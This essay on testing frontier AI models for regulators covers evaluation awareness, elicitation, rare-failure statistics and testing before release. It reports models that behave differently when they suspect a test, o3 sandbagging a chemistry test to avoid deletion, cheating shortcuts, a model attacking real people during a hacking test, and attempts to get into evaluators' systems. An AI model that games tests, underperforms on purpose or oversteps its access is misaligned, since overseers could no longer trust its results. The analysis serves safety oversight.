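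The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud while trying to show that diesel cars could run cleanly under strict American rules. In 2013 it had engineers at West Virginia University drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, yet it passed when California's air regulator tested it on rollers.

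Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the emissions limit. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, the company finally admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

Regulators then moved part of the test out of the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests in ordinary driving conditions and declined to describe them in advance. The EU was already preparing a test on public roads when the scandal broke, and new car models have had to pass it since September 2017. The EU at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road (168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80), partly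 to give manufacturers time to adapt.

The road test worked because Volkswagen's software checked for laboratory conditions. A frontier model may detect signs of a test in the task itself, wherever the test takes place. It may also have learned to do this in training without anyone intending it, so an inspector may not find a line of code responsible, and there may be no engineer to prosecute.

### How well models recognise tests

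Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, presents evidence from AISI's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also reported this figure.

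That figure doesn't show how well the model tells tests from real use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%, just as a classifier that flags every picture catches every illegal one. To measure how well the model tells them apart, researchers also need to check how often it suspects a test in conversations that weren't tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell whether each of 746 records of chats and agents' work came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). On the scale that Goyal and colleagues used for lie detectors, where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers beat that developer's older ones. But the models were answering a direct question, so the scores measure how well they can recognise a test when asked, not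 how often they think of it during a task.

Some models that seem to recognize a test are relying on the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 37 open models tested did better than chance at recognizing evaluations. When the researchers stopped the format from giving away a prompt's purpose, several of the better models fell to about chance, one of them from 0.68 to 0.51. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better.

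A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that in AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar result for six open models. A simple detector that read the models' internal state could separate tests from ordinary requests fairly well, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness. A regulator who searched a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests would therefore miss many cases.

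### Whether models act on it

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, the result is unaffected. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed, partly because recognising a test affects some models differently from others and can make their behaviour better or worse.

A frontier model may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut on a task designed to tempt it. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. A regulator who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating by a factor of almost five. The same change in instructions barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very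 tentative. It took a couple of days and compared the two versions on a single task.

Nayan and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects. Across 35 open models, the average rate of complying with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply and to 12.2% when the prompt stressed that the situation was real, so the models did not behave better only when told they would be assessed. Skill at spotting tests also predicted little else, as only one of 15 correlations between the measures of awareness was statistically significant.

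Heidari and colleagues' review finds the same disagreement in other work. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that test awareness had little effect on open models' behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions, so an apparent gain in safety may have come partly from the models detecting the test.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.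 Its stated belief in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse for attacking, and not only a cause.

The worry with tests of dangerous abilities is that a model will deliberately do badly. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could do this when prompted, but it found no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. O'Brien describes a case between the two, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that included a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the right answers and submitted a failing score. Researchers had planted that incentive to fail, but a law that keeps models with dangerous abilities off the market would create a similar one.

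Developers have some information that outsiders lack. Anthropic scores records of its own audits on whether the model's internal state links a suspicion that it is being tested to a choice it makes. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold score in 43% of these records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. A regulator would need to know both to set safeguards. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

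### Testing a model that expects a test

Keeping a test secret, as the Environmental Protection Agency did after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, stops the company from preparing for it. A regulator could skip the draft notice that Ofcom usually sends, or require the developer to disable logging, as the European Commission can. But the model still has to process the test questions, which may reveal that it is being tested.

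Records of real use are the nearest equivalent to a road test. A regulator could examine what the model did for customers and for the developer's own staff, when it was less likely to treat its task as an evaluation. But customer records don't exist before release, and no record can show how the model would handle a request that nobody made. The method also relies on software to spot bad behaviour among millions of records. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors detect misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

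Evaluators with deeper access can test more directly by finding the pattern in a model's internal state that goes with being in a test, weakening it, and running the same tasks again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 includes an experiment of this kind. If a model helped with 2% of harmful requests in the first run and 9% with the pattern weakened, the regulator should plan its safeguards around the 9%.

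The intervention can damage the model. At some settings, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues altered returned empty replies. A rise from 2% to 9% might then mean that the evaluators had broken the model's habit of refusing, rather than revealed how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. They could check by making random changes of the same size. If those also produced 9%, the result would be little evidence of evaluation awareness. And if the evaluators had found only part of the pattern, the model might still recognise the test.

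Until these methods improve, a regulator should give bad behaviour in a test more weight than good behaviour, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Why one run isn't enough

Unlike an image classifier, a frontier model may answer the same question differently each time, and its performance depends on the instructions and tools it is given. If testers do not do enough to draw out the model's abilities, a low score may reflect their efforts more than the model's limits.

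A model's test score can depend heavily on the tools and number of attempts it is given. In 2024, "SWE-agent" compared two ways of using GPT-4 Turbo to fix faults in real software. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it was given some of the code and asked for a repair, and 12.5% when it had tools to search files, edit code and run it. Google's Project Naptime, also in 2024, tested whether models could exploit a common kind of software flaw. When it gave them a debugger and other tools and allowed several attempts, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum.

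A model can also solve more problems when given more attempts, even without new tools. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports that a model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each, and found at least one correct repair for 56% when allowed 250 attempts. Further training can also improve performance, as it did for gpt-oss on biology questions.

Repeated attempts favour an attacker. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This matters most where the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually knows at once, whereas someone with a hundred different recipes for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory.

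Repetition also matters for tests of behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of the hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, AISI would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in a single run, and about a 10% chance in ten runs.

Poor testing can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that models sometimes cheat in its capability tests, and it treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Faulty tools can instead make a model look less capable. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports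 that teams in an exercise on biological risks had "significant operational issues" that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model.

The best way to avoid missing an ability is to let evaluators make many attempts, give the model good tools and train it further on dangerous tasks. A regulator can also test the evaluators on "password-locked" models, which researchers have built to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If a team can't recover the ability without the password, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

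Elicitation can only set a lower bound on a model's abilities. A better method may appear a month after the test, as SWE-agent did for GPT-4 Turbo after the model had been on sale for months. A regulator should therefore repeat important tests when tools improve, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. If the developer has published the weights, though, a worrying result will come too late to withdraw them.

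### Failures too rare to count

Basel backtesting relies on failures common enough to count, but a frontier model's worst failure may not happen even once during a test. If it doesn't, the "rule of three" still gives an upper limit on how common the failure could be.

If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

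*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The number of trials grows quickly as the target gets stricter:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even the last row may not be reassuring. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

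Checking the results may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If each trial took an hour, 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel could finish 300,000 trials in twelve and a half days. But a person who spent five minutes checking each result would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years. Software would have to do most of the checking, and if it caught only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double to 1 in 50,000.

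Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the scenario determines whether the model fails, the evaluator has 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10. Running the same scenarios more times would not lower that bound.

The failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records from tests, training and other internal work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which a model had got into outsiders' systems without permission, or about one per 120 million records. Anthropic already knew about all four. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 records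 of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and it found three incidents, or one per 47,000 records. The rate from the earlier search is a better guide to what happens when a model has the opportunity, though that search left out some records it should have included.

Evaluators can learn more from fewer trials by creating situations in which a failure is likely. The July hacking test produced unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, so a few dozen runs revealed a problem that might have gone unnoticed for months in ordinary conversations. But evaluators can't convert that rate into a rate for everyday use without knowing how often such situations arise.

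Harsher tests can't rule out a model that deliberately misbehaves only on rare occasions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes a test of whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that could do this reliably might pass 300,000 trials and still misbehave several times a day when widely used.

Even one catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic is too many, so a regulator has to look for warning signs. It could test separately whether a model can help a novice plan the work, obtain materials and correct laboratory mistakes. If the model did badly at one step, the plan would be less likely to succeed, but an attacker might get help with that step from a person or another model. A regulator can therefore use a low score to help judge the risk, but cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

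### Harm before release

A test just before release can be early enough for a new recommender algorithm, which has little effect on teenagers until a platform uses it to choose their videos. For a frontier model, the same test may come months after a theft became possible, because the model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist and a thief could take a version that the developer was still training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to attack a developer.

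It can also be unclear when a model counts as released. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. A legal duty to test whatever the public can use would have covered Fable 5 but missed Mythos 5, the more dangerous form.

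Companies' internal use of their models is another reason to test early. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The Hugging Face break-in was one example. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. At that pace, a model that no outsider has tested could do much of the work on its successor.

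Regulators could respond by setting several points at which a developer needs a test:

| Before the developer | Evaluators would |
|---|---|
| trains a model past a set level of capability | check the security of the weights and run short tests of dangerous abilities |
| lets staff and agents use it widely | test the helpful-only version in full, and the agents with the permissions they will have |
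| gives it to any customer, including selected partners | test the safeguards in the form that each group will get |
| makes a major change to the weights, tools or safeguards | repeat the tests that the change could affect |

Early tests have risks of their own, because evaluators work with models that lack safeguards. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened during hacking tests, when a set-up mistake connected Claude to the open internet. After its own incident in July, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, after it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a regulator had required those tests before developers could use a model internally,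 it would have had to choose between delaying the developers and letting them use untested models.

The results of an early test also go out of date, because further training can add abilities or change how the model behaves. Testing every saved version would be impractical, but a regulator could base the depth of testing on what the developer lets the model do. A model that only answers researchers' questions on an isolated computer might need a short test, whereas one that can change the company's code or run its own experiments would need a full one. The developer would have to tell the regulator before granting those permissions, and the regulator would need access to the company's records to check that it had done so.
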